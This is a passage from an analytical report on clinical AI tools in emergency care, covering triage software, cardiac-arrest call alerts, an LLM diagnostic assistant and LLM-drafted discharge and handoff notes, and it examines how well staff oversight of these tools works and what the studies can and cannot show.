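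How hospitals use such data will affect the data. UMass Memorial assured the nurses' union that nurses would have the final say and would not get into trouble for overriding KATE. Inspira Health, another KATE user, has performance dashboards for individual nurses, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI and triage redesign*. Inspira presents KATE as supportive rather than punitive and uses the dashboards to target training. However, if such a dashboard counted agreement with the software as accuracy, nurses would have a reason to agree even when they had doubts.

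### Mount Sinai: does adding the nurse help?

*Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025), a study at six Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, seems to suggest that adding nurses' predictions to a good model does not improve its accuracy. The researchers asked 574 triage nurses to predict, yes or no, whether each patient would be admitted, and compared their answers with a model's predictions for 46,912 visits in September and October 2024. Nurses were right 81.6% of the time and identified 64.8% of the patients who were admitted. The model was right 85.4% of the time and identified 70.8%. At a stricter threshold, the model's accuracy was 86.7%, and adding the nurse's answer as a vote changed it to 86.2%.

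Accuracy is a weak measure here because only about 19% of these patients were admitted. Predicting that no patient would be admitted would have been right about 81% of the time, almost as often as the nurses were.

The comparison also did not separate the model from the nurse, because the model's inputs included the nurse's written notes and the triage level the nurse had assigned. The triage level was one of the model's three strongest single predictors. Adding the nurse's vote therefore mostly repeated information the model already had. A yes-or-no vote also leaves out how sure the nurse was. Nover and colleagues cite an earlier study in which nurses did worse overall than a simple scoring tool but outperformed it when they were confident that a patient would be admitted.

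Even a perfect test of admission forecasts would provide little evidence about how to supervise triage, because urgency differs from the need for admission. A patient with a severe allergic reaction needs treatment immediately but may go home that evening, while a patient with a broken hip will certainly be admitted but may be stable enough to wait. In Mount Sinai's records, more than a third of patients at level 1 were not admitted. Mount Sinai's *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care* presents the model as a way to tackle overcrowding, where a wrong forecast mostly results in an empty bed or a late request for one.

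The nurses also did not supervise the model. They made their own predictions, with no AI advice to judge or correct, and the researchers did not test the model in live use. Oversight matters most when the software is badly wrong about a patient, as with the man with the sore shoulder, but such cases are rare and would hardly affect an average over 46,912 visits.

### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

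AHRQ's *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department* reports that at Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, Black patients had 20% greater odds of mistriage than white patients. TriageGO's developers hope that a tool based on outcomes will narrow such gaps. *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025) examines whether it does, using the period after the Yale New Haven rollout. The webinar notice summarises the finding as better detection of severe illness, "especially for marginalized groups". The claim is plausible but needs independent confirmation, because the notice's wording is promotional and three of the study's seven authors list Beckman Coulter as an affiliation.

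Nurses could undo some of the benefit when they override the algorithm. Romero Milà and Coggan examined patients whom an algorithm classed as lower risk but whom nurses had given a more urgent level. Racial and ethnic disparities were concentrated in this group. Nurses more often gave higher priority to white patients than to Black and Hispanic patients with comparable symptoms. The gap was smaller or absent when the nurse and the algorithm both rated the risk as high.

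This complicates the case for giving nurses more freedom to raise a patient's level. A nurse who notices that a man is grey and sweating is using judgement that may, across thousands of patients, favour some groups over others. Removing that judgement would reduce the disparity, but nothing else would catch what the model cannot measure. A hospital can instead compare overrides by patient group and review the cases where nurses did not give the patient the benefit of the doubt.

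### Faster departments and the time to talk

The 2026 economic evaluation shows a financial reason hospitals may want TriageGO, regardless of its effect on oversight. Revenue at the three departments rose by $15.4 million over the 180-day periods, mainly because visits rose by 9.6%. Levin and colleagues estimated costs in two ways rather than measuring them, and both estimates assumed a profit margin of 5.8% before TriageGO. The extra visits added $12.6 million to the margin if most costs are fixed, as hospital managers usually assume, but only $0.9 million if every visit costs the same, as policy analysts often assume.

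The larger figure depends on crediting TriageGO with the whole rise in visits. But the researchers attribute only a 5% shorter stay to the tool, and in their model a 5% shorter stay makes room for about 5% more patients. On that basis, the gain under the managers' method is roughly $5.6 million, before subtracting the cost of the software. Some of the remaining increase may reflect patients returning to emergency departments after the pandemic. Danaher funded the evaluation.

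The departments handled 7,795 extra visits without adding staff. Shorter stays may have offset much of the extra work, but every new patient still needs triage, an examination and at least one handoff. The studies did not measure whether staff had more or less time to talk to each other.

TriageGO also changes what clinicians can infer from the triage level a nurse passes on to them. After the rollout, levels 4 and 5 included many patients who would previously have been at level 3, so a physician who reads "4" in the usual way may underestimate how ill the patient could be. The level also doesn't show whether the nurse agreed with the software, overrode it, or wanted a level that the one-step limit did not allow. Brooks cites research suggesting that rating a patient as too urgent can bias the staff who see the patient next. Rating a patient as not urgent enough might bias them in the opposite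 direction.

Neither the TriageGO studies nor the Mount Sinai study recorded conversations between triage nurses, charge nurses and physicians, so they do not show how often a nurse who doubted a recommendation asked a colleague, whether the charge nurse moved a worrying patient forward despite the assigned level, or whether physicians questioned levels more or less once software was involved. *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage*, a review of the wider field by Hong, Crowder and colleagues, also finds that the integration of these tools into nurses' work remains poorly defined. Kaiser Permanente is designing its own triage tool with nurses and physicians for 21 emergency departments. It plans to measure the timeliness of care for critically ill patients, the identification of fast-track patients and length of stay. An observer at the triage desk for a few shifts before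 and after the launch could also record the conversations.

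## Two accurate tools that changed little: emergency calls in Copenhagen and an emergency department assistant

A triage nurse has to choose a triage level for every patient, so TriageGO's advice always reaches someone about to make that decision. Staff can more easily ignore two other tools. One analyzes emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerts the dispatcher handling the call when it detects signs of a possible cardiac arrest. The other, an LLM-based assistant called Shaked, suggests diagnoses and treatments to doctors in an Israeli emergency department. Both did well when researchers checked their outputs, but giving them to staff made little measurable difference.

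### A model that listens for cardiac arrest

In a cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping blood. The chance of survival drops by about 10% with every minute without cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), in which someone pushes on the patient's chest to keep blood moving. A dispatcher who recognises the arrest can talk the caller through CPR before the ambulance arrives.

Recognising a cardiac arrest by telephone is hard because the dispatcher depends on a bystander's description. A woman whose husband has collapsed might say that he is breathing because she hears him snoring, when he may in fact be gasping, as many people do shortly after their heart stops. *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 62 studies and found that callers and dispatchers often mistake these gasps for normal breathing. Dispatchers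 also get little practice. Copenhagen has about 65 of them, mostly nurses, and each handles only 10 to 20 arrests a year, according to *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021). That paper assesses the tool, and two of its authors were also among the researchers who tested it.

The Danish company Corti built the software with Copenhagen's emergency service. It transcribes the call and looks for patterns in the questions and answers. The estimated probability of cardiac arrest rises if the caller says the patient is unconscious, and rises again if the caller mentions blue lips. An earlier version also used background noise, but passing buses and scraping chairs sounded like gasping and set off false alarms. The designers therefore limited the software to words. This reduced the false alarms, but it also means the software can't detect the husband's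 gasping and can use only his wife's statement that he is snoring.

### Why four in five alerts are false

In *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019) tested the model on recordings of 108,607 calls from 2014. Of these calls, 918 concerned a cardiac arrest.

| | Model | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests recognised (sensitivity) | 84.1% | 72.5% |
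| Other calls correctly ruled out (specificity) | 97.3% | 98.8% |
| Median time to recognition | 44 seconds | 54 seconds |

The model caught 117 arrests that the dispatchers had missed, and the dispatchers caught only 10 that the model missed.

The model's positive predictive value was 21%, despite a specificity of 97.3%, because there were more than 100 other calls for every cardiac arrest. It flagged 772 of the 918 arrests (84.1%) and about 2,900 of the other 107,689 calls (2.7%), so only 772 of roughly 3,700 alerts were correct.

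Detecting more arrests would barely raise the share of alerts that are correct. If the model had detected all 918 arrests, about 24% of its alerts would have been correct. At the existing sensitivity, specificity would have to rise to about 99.3% for half of the alerts to be correct.

CORDIS's *Artificial intelligence detects cardiac arrest in emergency calls*, a summary of an EU-funded project, credits the software with reducing undetected arrests by 43%. The figure probably comes from this retrospective study, in which dispatchers missed 253 arrests and the model missed 146, or 42% fewer. But no dispatcher saw an alert during those calls, so the software had not yet helped anyone detect an arrest.

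### The randomised trial

In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2021), Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues ran the same model on live calls from September 2018 to December 2019. When the model detected a possible cardiac arrest, the system randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or suppressed it. The alert was conspicuous, but dispatchers could ignore it. Those who agreed with it were to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor immediately. According to Zicari and colleagues, dispatchers also had instructions to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing.

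The trial randomised 5,242 calls, but its main analysis covers only 654, mostly because the other alerts were false.

| | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert suppressed (336 arrests) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. On average, dispatchers recognised the arrest 20 seconds after the alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared when the system suppressed it.

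The alert may still have helped. The counts are compatible with anything from about 2 percentage points fewer recognised arrests to about 7 points more. The researchers planned the trial to detect an improvement of 10 points, based on the gap between the model and dispatchers in the earlier study. Since dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of these arrests, even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 points.

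Dispatchers did so well because the trial counted only arrests that the model had flagged, and those calls usually sound like arrests to dispatchers too. Of all 1,110 arrests among the calls that the model processed, dispatchers recognised 77.5% and the model 85.0%. The researchers told Zicari and colleagues that dispatchers and the model tended to miss the same patients. In a later analysis of the arrests that the model missed, Juul Grabmayr and colleagues report that the caller described a different condition in 31% and normal breathing in 28%, and that there was a language barrier in 23%. All of these can mislead dispatchers too.

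The trial also cannot show how the false alerts affected the conversations they interrupted, because its main comparison leaves those calls out.

### Why the alert made so little difference

Blomberg and colleagues mainly blame dispatchers' failure to follow the alerts. They suggest dispatchers needed more training and more confidence in the model, and the model needed better specificity. This explanation has some merit, since following every alert would have caught the 22 arrests that dispatchers missed despite seeing an alert. But 22 calls out of 318 is a small share. Following the alerts would also have saved about 20 seconds on the other arrests, though dispatchers may have spent some of that time on oversight by asking about breathing again, as instructed.

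The researchers also point out that dispatchers may have learned from the alerts they saw and applied what they learned to calls without alerts, which would hide some of the benefit. Duke chose not to randomise patients partly because of the same problem.

Zicari and colleagues add several untested hypotheses. Dispatchers may have distrusted the alert, grown tired of false alarms or seen the tool as a way of exposing their mistakes. The alert came with no explanation. Dispatchers had also helped to design it, and may have preferred a design that put little pressure on them.

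The assessment also found that ambulance crews had no structured way to tell dispatchers what they discovered at the scene. This lack of feedback may matter more than the design of the alert. The emergency service could probably fix it fairly cheaply, because the researchers had already matched the calls to Denmark's cardiac arrest registry for the trial.

Giving CPR instructions was also a weak point. Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised 93% of the arrests but began CPR instructions in only 65%. Some callers could not reach the patient, but 89% were at the patient's side. An alert about the diagnosis does little to help a caller who is frightened or doesn't know where to put their hands. UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* describes a tool for giving these instructions, but the researchers compared its instructions with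 dispatchers' on only 12 real calls.

### Should dispatchers have to obey?

Zicari and colleagues raise the possibility that patients die because dispatchers are allowed to ignore the model. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that acting on every alert, including the suppressed ones, would have identified 54 more cardiac arrests. It would also have added 1,519 full emergency responses, an increase of 2.7%, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. The increase is that small because about two-thirds of the false alerts concerned patients who got a full response anyway.

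A compulsory response is easier to defend in Copenhagen than in Nevada, where the protocol called for a treatment that could have seriously harmed the patient. CPR can break the ribs of someone who doesn't need it, but a conscious person would probably resist before it went on for long. The main drawback is that an ambulance and a doctor are unavailable to someone else. But the trial did not test compulsory responses, and the 54 extra arrests are missed diagnoses rather than lives saved.

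Copenhagen put the system into routine use in autumn 2020, a few months before the trial's disappointing result appeared in print.

### Later work on emergency calls

Juul Grabmayr and colleagues searched for studies up to June 2024 and found no other randomised trial of ways to help dispatchers recognise cardiac arrest. In one of the Danish studies they reviewed, recognition rose from 82% to 93% after dispatchers were trained to use their existing question protocol on every call. The comparison was not randomised, but an ambulance service with no AI tool should probably try this training first.

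A Swedish trial has since tested AI on a different dispatch decision, choosing which of several waiting low-priority patients gets an ambulance when one becomes free (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026, *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*). The dispatcher selected the patients on the screen and pressed a button. In a random half of these situations, the software marked the patient at highest risk. Whether or not a patient was marked, the dispatcher then conferred with the nurses who had taken the calls and sent the ambulance.

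The ambulance went to the sickest patient, judged by the first vital signs taken afterwards, in 68.3% of situations with the software's advice and 62.5% without it. The difference barely reached statistical significance, and the researchers stopped at 1,245 situations instead of the planned 1,500 because one of them needed the study for a doctoral thesis.

If the effect is real, the timing of the advice may help explain it. The Swedish dispatchers already knew they had a choice to make and had asked for help with it. The software ranked patients who all needed an ambulance, so it could rank them wrongly but could not raise a false alarm. But the trial covers only cases where a dispatcher pressed the button, so it doesn't show how often busy staff would press it.

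The Ottawa Hospital's *Can AI help 9-1-1 telecommunicators save lives by detecting more cardiac arrests?* describes a planned Canadian study that comes closer to repeating the Copenhagen trial. Call centres will alternate between periods with and without an AI aid that shows how likely a cardiac arrest is and the reasons for that estimate. The researchers will measure call takers' trust in the aid and use of it, recognition of arrests, CPR and survival. Explanations might persuade call takers to act on correct alerts, but they could also make wrong alerts more convincing.

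### Shaked: good advice that doctors stopped opening

Neurologist Shahar Shelly led the development of Shaked at Rambam Health Care Campus, a hospital in Haifa. The software reads a patient's history, symptoms and test results, suggests diagnoses and treatments, and answers doctors' questions about the patient. *Rambam-Developed AI System Identifies Hidden Medical Emergencies* (2026), published by AFORAM, a charity that supports the hospital, describes a young woman who appeared to be having a stroke. Shaked flagged a complex dental procedure she had had two weeks earlier. A specialist then diagnosed inflamed gums, and the team avoided an emergency brain scan.

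In that account, the software changed which specialist the doctors turned to. Someone has to check such advice, because the same suggestion could have delayed urgent treatment if the woman had been having a stroke.

The main evaluation, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, followed 1,138 patients in two parallel emergency units over four weeks, according to *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026). Doctors in one unit could use Shaked, and the other unit worked as usual. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers detected no adverse events. Patients stayed 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations with specialists took 9.4 minutes less in the unit with Shaked, but the difference was not statistically significant.

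Yesil also reports that use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study. The odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift.

The hospital's supporters describe much better results. In July 2026, Technion UK (2026) reported the developers' claim that Shaked had cut the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for specialists by 25 minutes. The claim may refer to a different period or interval, so it does not strictly contradict the study, but the study deserves more weight because it had a comparison unit.

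Its comparison was still not randomised, as far as the public record shows. A registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2025), apparently for the same project, lists it as observational, with length of stay as the main outcome. Differences between the two units' patients or doctors could therefore have hidden a real benefit or produced a false one. Length of stay is also hard for such a tool to change, because patients spend much of it waiting for tests, scans and beds. If Shaked saved 20 minutes whenever a doctor opened it, and doctors opened it for half of their patients, the average stay of nearly five hours would fall by only 10 minutes.

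### What a first live study can establish

Yesil describes the evaluation as a stage 1 trial under DECIDE-AI, a guideline for reporting early live evaluations of clinical decision support. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) developed it through two rounds of expert consultation and published it as *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*. The guideline covers the step between testing a model on old records and running a large trial, when researchers try the tool on a small scale with real staff and patients to see how it performs, whether it causes obvious harm and how people use it.

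Following the guideline makes a study easier to judge, because readers learn who used the tool, how it fitted into their work and what went wrong, but it doesn't make the results more reliable.

A study like Shaked's can reveal common problems but not rare ones. If doctors opened the tool for 300 patients and none were harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1 in 100. If one output in a sample of 100 was poor, the true rate could be about 1 in 20. "Clinically appropriate" is also a modest standard, because advice can meet it without adding anything the doctor didn't already know.

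Few emergency department tools have reached even this stage of testing. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies from three databases, published between January 2015 and February 2025. Of the 20 that could be used to assess real-world evaluation, eight tested a tool live or prospectively, and seven used only past records. Most of the others asked people for their views or tested how they used the tool.

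Across the field, the share of studies that are "live or prospective" is probably lower than eight in 20, because the review looked for implementation studies and left out many papers that only develop a model. The category is also broad enough to include a model that runs on current patients without showing its results to anyone. On the other hand, the search found only 194 records before removing duplicates, so it may have missed some live studies, and it ended too early to include Shaked's. Saleem and colleagues conclude that successful adoption was more consistently associated with good integration into records and routines than with accuracy. Shaked's study fits that conclusion well, though 23 very different studies are weak evidence for a general rule.

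### Reading a fall in use

The most informative result of the Shaked study is that use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the month. Yesil attributes this to fatigue during shifts, but doctors' hours start again with each shift, so tiredness within a shift cannot explain a decline over the month unless shifts got longer or the rota changed. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned which patients it was worth opening the tool for.

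The decline within a shift is a separate finding, and a steep one. Take a doctor who opens Shaked for 60% of patients at the start of a shift, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If the odds fall by 28% every hour, the doctor opens it for 29% of patients after four hours and about 10% after eight. (The 60% is invented, and the real decline may not be so regular.)

Fatigue is only one possible reason. Later in a shift, a doctor may also have more patients waiting or may be finishing work on patients whose diagnosis is already clear. To separate these explanations, the researchers would need to compare doctors at the same hour of their shifts on quiet and busy days.

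Falling use isn't always bad. Yesil reports that the odds of using Shaked were about three times as high for radiology consultations, so doctors seem to have chosen when to open it. A tired doctor who skips the tool loses its advice but also avoids relying on text they are too tired to check.

For these reasons, a usage rate has some of the same problems as TriageGO's agreement rate. It is still worth reporting, because a tool cannot help a patient if nobody opens it. The rate is more useful when broken down by week and by hour of the shift, since an average for the whole month would have hidden both declines. Software logs also record what doctors do, instead of relying on their survey answers about what they trust. *New Reporting Guidelines for Healthcare AIs Released* reports that DECIDE-AI's developers left user trust out of their recommendations because there is no accepted way to measure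 it.

### Interrupting a conversation or waiting for a click

The Copenhagen alert and Shaked failed in different ways, so they need different remedies. The alert appears automatically, but the dispatcher is already listening, asking questions and deciding what to send. To use the alert, she has to turn it into another question for the caller. When doctors have to open Shaked themselves, it doesn't interrupt them, but they have to spend time on it before knowing whether its advice will help. Skipping it can be sensible when the waiting room is full.

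Better accuracy would help in Copenhagen, where most alerts are false, but it would do little for Shaked if 99% of its outputs are already appropriate.

Swapping the two designs would not work well. A dispatcher who doesn't suspect a cardiac arrest has no reason to open a tool that detects one, so the software has to alert the dispatcher automatically. If Shaked interrupted doctors about every patient, it would add to the alerts they already ignore. Tools that staff open themselves are better suited to decisions they know are difficult, such as which patient gets the only ambulance or which scan to order. For Shaked, that could mean showing its advice when a doctor requests a radiology consultation, since doctors already tended to want it then.

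Copenhagen could also make its alert more specific. In the 2014 recordings, dispatchers did not ask about consciousness in 13% of the arrests that only the model caught, compared with 4% of the arrests that dispatchers recognised. The software has a transcript of the call, so it could check whether the dispatcher has asked and, if not, display that question instead of a general warning. This would not help with most of the missed arrests, in which the dispatcher did ask. For the man in the kitchen, a more useful prompt would tell the dispatcher to have his wife put her hand on his belly and say so each time it rises. Some dispatch centres in France and Singapore already use this method without AI.

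## AI-drafted notes: discharge papers, handoffs and intensive care rounds

Doctors in Haifa could choose not to open Shaked, but a doctor who lets an LLM draft a patient's discharge papers has to read and sign the draft. Hospitals rely on this check to keep the model's mistakes out of the record. In October 2026, researchers posted a preprint of a trial that tested it in a paediatric emergency department. They counted the mistakes in the AI drafts, then checked which remained after clinicians had signed.

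### What clinicians caught and what they missed

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial that randomised 153 children who were going home. Some got discharge papers assembled from standard templates. For the others, an LLM running on the hospital's own computers wrote a first draft. The analysis covers 117 children, 58 of whom had an AI draft. Clinicians edited 48 of those drafts before signing.

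| Mistake in the AI draft | Found in drafts | Corrected | Left in the signed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim with no support in the record | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 | 16 |

Clinicians removed 82% of the unsupported claims (95% interval about 61% to 93%) but corrected only 27% of the wrongly expanded abbreviations (13% to 48%). The counts are small, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap because the intervals don't overlap. The intervals assume that the errors are independent, so if the model misread the same abbreviation in several children's papers, the trial provides less evidence than 22 independent errors would.

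The remaining errors seem to have been mostly minor, and none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records for physicians was rated as seriously consequential. But with only 58 AI-assisted records, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as 5%. The trial took place at a single hospital, and nearly a quarter of the randomised children were not included in the analysis.

Families did not understand the papers any better, which was the main outcome tested. At follow-up, the two groups differed by −0.01 in how well their understanding matched the record (interval −0.12 to 0.10). In two earlier experiments, reported in *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, 341 online volunteers and 791 medical and nursing students in Turin read either a conventional letter or one that GPT-4 had written to be accessible, and those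 who read the GPT-4 letter scored higher. But they had only the letter, while parents leaving an emergency department have usually also heard a doctor or nurse explain what to do. That conversation may matter more than the wording of the papers.

### Why a wrong abbreviation is hard to see

The trial's counts don't show why clinicians missed so many wrong expansions, but a hypothetical example suggests a reason. A doctor examines a four-year-old with a fever and types "treated for OM in March". She means otitis media, a middle ear infection, but OM can also stand for osteomyelitis, a bone infection.

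If the draft adds a chest X-ray that the child never had, the sentence stands out to the doctor, who was there an hour ago and remembers that there was no X-ray. A mistaken "treated for osteomyelitis in March" is harder to spot. The month is right, the sentence is in the right part of the history, and osteomyelitis is a real diagnosis that children get. The draft no longer includes the doctor's own shorthand, so it gives her nothing to compare the word with. She also knows what she meant, and people who know what a text should mean often miss mistakes in it.

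Any harm would come later, when another doctor sees the child with a sore leg and may look for a relapse of a bone infection the child never had.

Leaving abbreviations unexpanded would not be safe either. Toomath and Hibbert (2025) describe them as a significant cause of miscommunication among health workers, and studied prompts that expand abbreviations in electronic discharge letters at a Sydney hospital. Prompting the doctor during typing seems safer than having a model guess afterwards, because the doctor knows what the abbreviation means. Another simple remedy would be to print the original abbreviation next to the model's expansion until somebody confirms the expansion.

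Omissions are even harder to notice. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) examined GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. Of these, 42% contained invented information and 47% left out relevant information. GPT-4 is now an old model, so those rates should not be applied to current ones. Inventions were most common in the plan for the patient, and omissions in the history and the examination findings. A doctor with one minute to check a draft could therefore check the plan for decisions nobody made and the examination for missing findings. Most of the errors were unlikely to do much harm, with an average score of 0.57 on a harm scale that goes up to 7.

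### When editing makes a draft worse

Doctors can also remove correct information from AI drafts. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) asked six emergency physicians at a hospital in Seoul to write discharge notes for 50 past cases. After an hour's break, the physicians edited an LLM's drafts for the same cases. Three other physicians then rated the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing how each was written.

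| Average rating | Written by hand | LLM draft | Draft after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

The edited notes were better than the handwritten ones on every measure, but less complete and less correct than the drafts the physicians had started from. Some of the loss of completeness is probably an acceptable trade-off for shorter notes. The fall in correctness is harder to justify, but it was only 0.07 points, and the raters agreed less about correctness than about any other measure. They also saw each draft six times, once alongside each physician's notes, and may have recognised it. When the researchers counted only the first viewing, the differences in completeness and correctness were no longer significant. The study gives some reason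 to doubt that editing always improves a draft, but it doesn't show that editing makes drafts worse.

Song and colleagues also checked the 50 drafts for invented details and found one case, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced, though a single case is very weak evidence about the effect of experience. The result fits the paediatric trial, in which clinicians also caught most of the unsupported claims.

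The physicians took a median of 32 seconds to edit a draft, compared with 69.5 seconds to write a note by hand. They had already written up the same cases, so these figures probably overstate the time saved, and the physicians may have spotted more errors than they would have in a draft about a patient they barely remembered. The draft largely determined what went into the note, since the edited notes were closer to the drafts than to the notes the physicians wrote by hand, a pattern seen in five of the six physicians.

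After the LLM in the Korean software writes its draft, fixed rules add sentences about what staff told the patient, chosen according to the diagnosis. In one example, about a man who fell on the stairs, the added text records that someone explained the possibility of tiny fractures and the risk of wound infection. The software works from the initial record and the list of prescriptions, which don't show whether that conversation took place. Doctors have long pasted in similar sentences by hand, but that requires a doctor to choose to add them. With the software, a physician who signs after 32 seconds may be certifying advice that the patient never got.

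### Comparing the draft with the signed note

Clinicians edited 83% of the drafts in the paediatric trial, but 20 of the 44 errors in the table went uncorrected. Like TriageGO's agreement rate, the edit rate is a poor measure of oversight, because it counts trivial changes such as moved commas and doesn't show how many errors clinicians missed.

Yesil recommends that hospitals compare the unedited drafts with the signed records. This is the right place to start, but on its own it would miss the most important errors, the ones the doctor overlooked, because they are identical in both versions. It would not have found the 16 surviving abbreviations, for example. The auditor also needs the notes that the model worked from, and sometimes has to ask the person who typed them.

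With all three, an auditor can count four things:

- errors in the draft that the clinician corrected
- errors that the clinician left in
- correct facts that the clinician deleted
- new errors that the clinician added

The paediatric trial reports the first two for each of its two kinds of error. The Korean ratings suggest that the others are worth counting too. Studies should also report results by type of error, since the paediatric trial's overall correction rate of 55% (24 of 44) would have hidden the difference between the two kinds.

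Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) made a far larger comparison of drafts with final notes in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, but did not check either for accuracy. They searched 62,811 pairs of draft and final note sections from University of California outpatient clinics for hedges, words such as "likely" or "possible" that show how sure the writer is. Within the passages they rewrote, clinicians added hedges in 4,803 sections where there had been none, and removed all of them in 3,135.

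A change of this kind can matter a great deal in acute care, where a tentative label such as "urinary infection" tends to be treated as more certain as it passes from team to team. But some of the increase in hedges arose because the rewritten passages were longer, and in the sections that contained hedges, the number per word hardly changed. The individual word swaps are better evidence, and the most frequent was from "likely" to "possibly". Still, counting words cannot show whether "possibly" described the patient more accurately.

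*Actionable Feedback* (2026) uses categories that would suit an audit better. It has separate categories for specific facts that the LLM left vague, changes in certainty, contradictions, and material that only one version contains, and it ignores differences in wording. Its rules resolve every contradiction in the clinician's favour because the aim is to teach a model what clinicians want, but an audit of oversight has to allow for the clinician being wrong.

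The hospital also has to keep the drafts to track how often staff use them. *Phase 1 Implementation of LLM-generated Discharge Summaries showing high Adoption* (Nadalini, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes a nine-week pilot at a Dutch academic hospital that produced 379 drafts. Staff copied text from the draft in 58.5% of admissions, but the researchers could identify LLM text in only 29.1% of the final letters. Checking only the final letters would have missed about half the cases in which staff had used the tool.

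Approval by doctors is the weakest of these measures. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* reports a study of 1,294 hospital stays, half with AI-generated summaries and half with the clinicians' originals. Twelve doctors, who did not know which were which, approved 92% of the AI summaries with only minor changes and 70% of the clinicians' summaries. This is good evidence that doctors found the AI summaries clear and usable, and it shows how poor many human summaries are. But approval reflects only the errors that doctors noticed. If these doctors were as bad at spotting a plausible wrong term as those in the paediatric trial, they could have approved summaries containing a good number of false statements.

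An audit of routine notes will also include few dangerous errors, because such errors are rare. To see how clinicians respond to them, researchers have planted wrong treatment advice in simulated emergencies.

### Handoff notes from the emergency department to the ward

A handoff note goes to a colleague who is about to take over the patient, so there is less time to catch a mistake than with a discharge letter, which a family doctor may read days later.

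In an early test at a New York hospital, Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a small LLM to write handoff notes for patients moving from the emergency department to a ward (*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*). Three emergency physicians rated the model's notes and the original physician-written notes for 50 patients. The model's notes scored 4.04 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.06 for safety, compared with 4.36 and 4.50 for the physicians' notes.

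Missing information and faulty reasoning in the model's notes posed more risk than invented facts, which are the main public concern about LLMs. The inventions were few and posed little or no risk. Of the 150 ratings the three physicians gave, 13 put the risk from missing information at the second most serious level, and 11 did so for faulty logic. None of the ratings of the human notes in those two categories were that serious. The physicians judged no error in either set to be life-threatening.

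The model's notes, however, scored higher than the physicians' notes on every automated measure, often by a wide margin. Most of those measures reward similarity to a reference text, and the references came from the same collection of physician-corrected notes that the researchers had used to train the model. A hospital that chose a product based on such scores could easily pick the less safe option.

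The model was built on Llama 2, which is several generations old, and a current model would probably do better. The more lasting limitation is that nobody used these notes to hand over a patient, and the physicians only judged them afterwards as documents.

One review comes closer to practice because the judges were nurses who receive patients. *Pediatric nurses put AI-generated surgical handoffs to the test* (Hagland, 2026) reports a conference talk by two nurse leaders at Children's Health in Dallas, where surgeons had adopted a tool that summarises their notes after an operation for the intensive care nurses who take over the child's care. The nursing team evaluated 117 summaries on nine qualities. The AI versions did better than the surgeons' own on seven, including thoroughness, usefulness and clarity, but they were not always accurate or up to date.

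A summary for a child who has just come out of surgery needs both of those qualities. A clear, well-organised summary that names the wrong drain or still lists the morning's drug dose is worse than a scrappy but correct one, partly because readers are more likely to trust it. The talk did not cover patient outcomes, and the ratings are the nurses' opinions, though nurses are the right people to ask about usefulness.

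The tool also spelled out the surgeons' abbreviations. Lindsey Patto, one of the speakers, said that the expanded text takes longer to read and can make a nurse wonder whether it is what the surgeon meant. The paediatric trial had a related problem on the writer's side, where the emergency doctor overlooks a wrong expansion because she knows what she meant. A nurse reading the surgeon's note doesn't have that knowledge. If she rings the surgeon to check, she is supervising the tool well, but the call might not have been needed had the tool kept the abbreviation.

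In the National Nurses United survey, many nurses complained that automated handoff reports did not match their own assessments. The Dallas review suggests that this complaint can be justified even when the automated reports are better written than the human ones.

### What a conversation does that a note cannot

A handoff note transfers facts, but a spoken handoff also lets the receiver ask questions and read back what they have understood, so the speaker can correct any misunderstanding.

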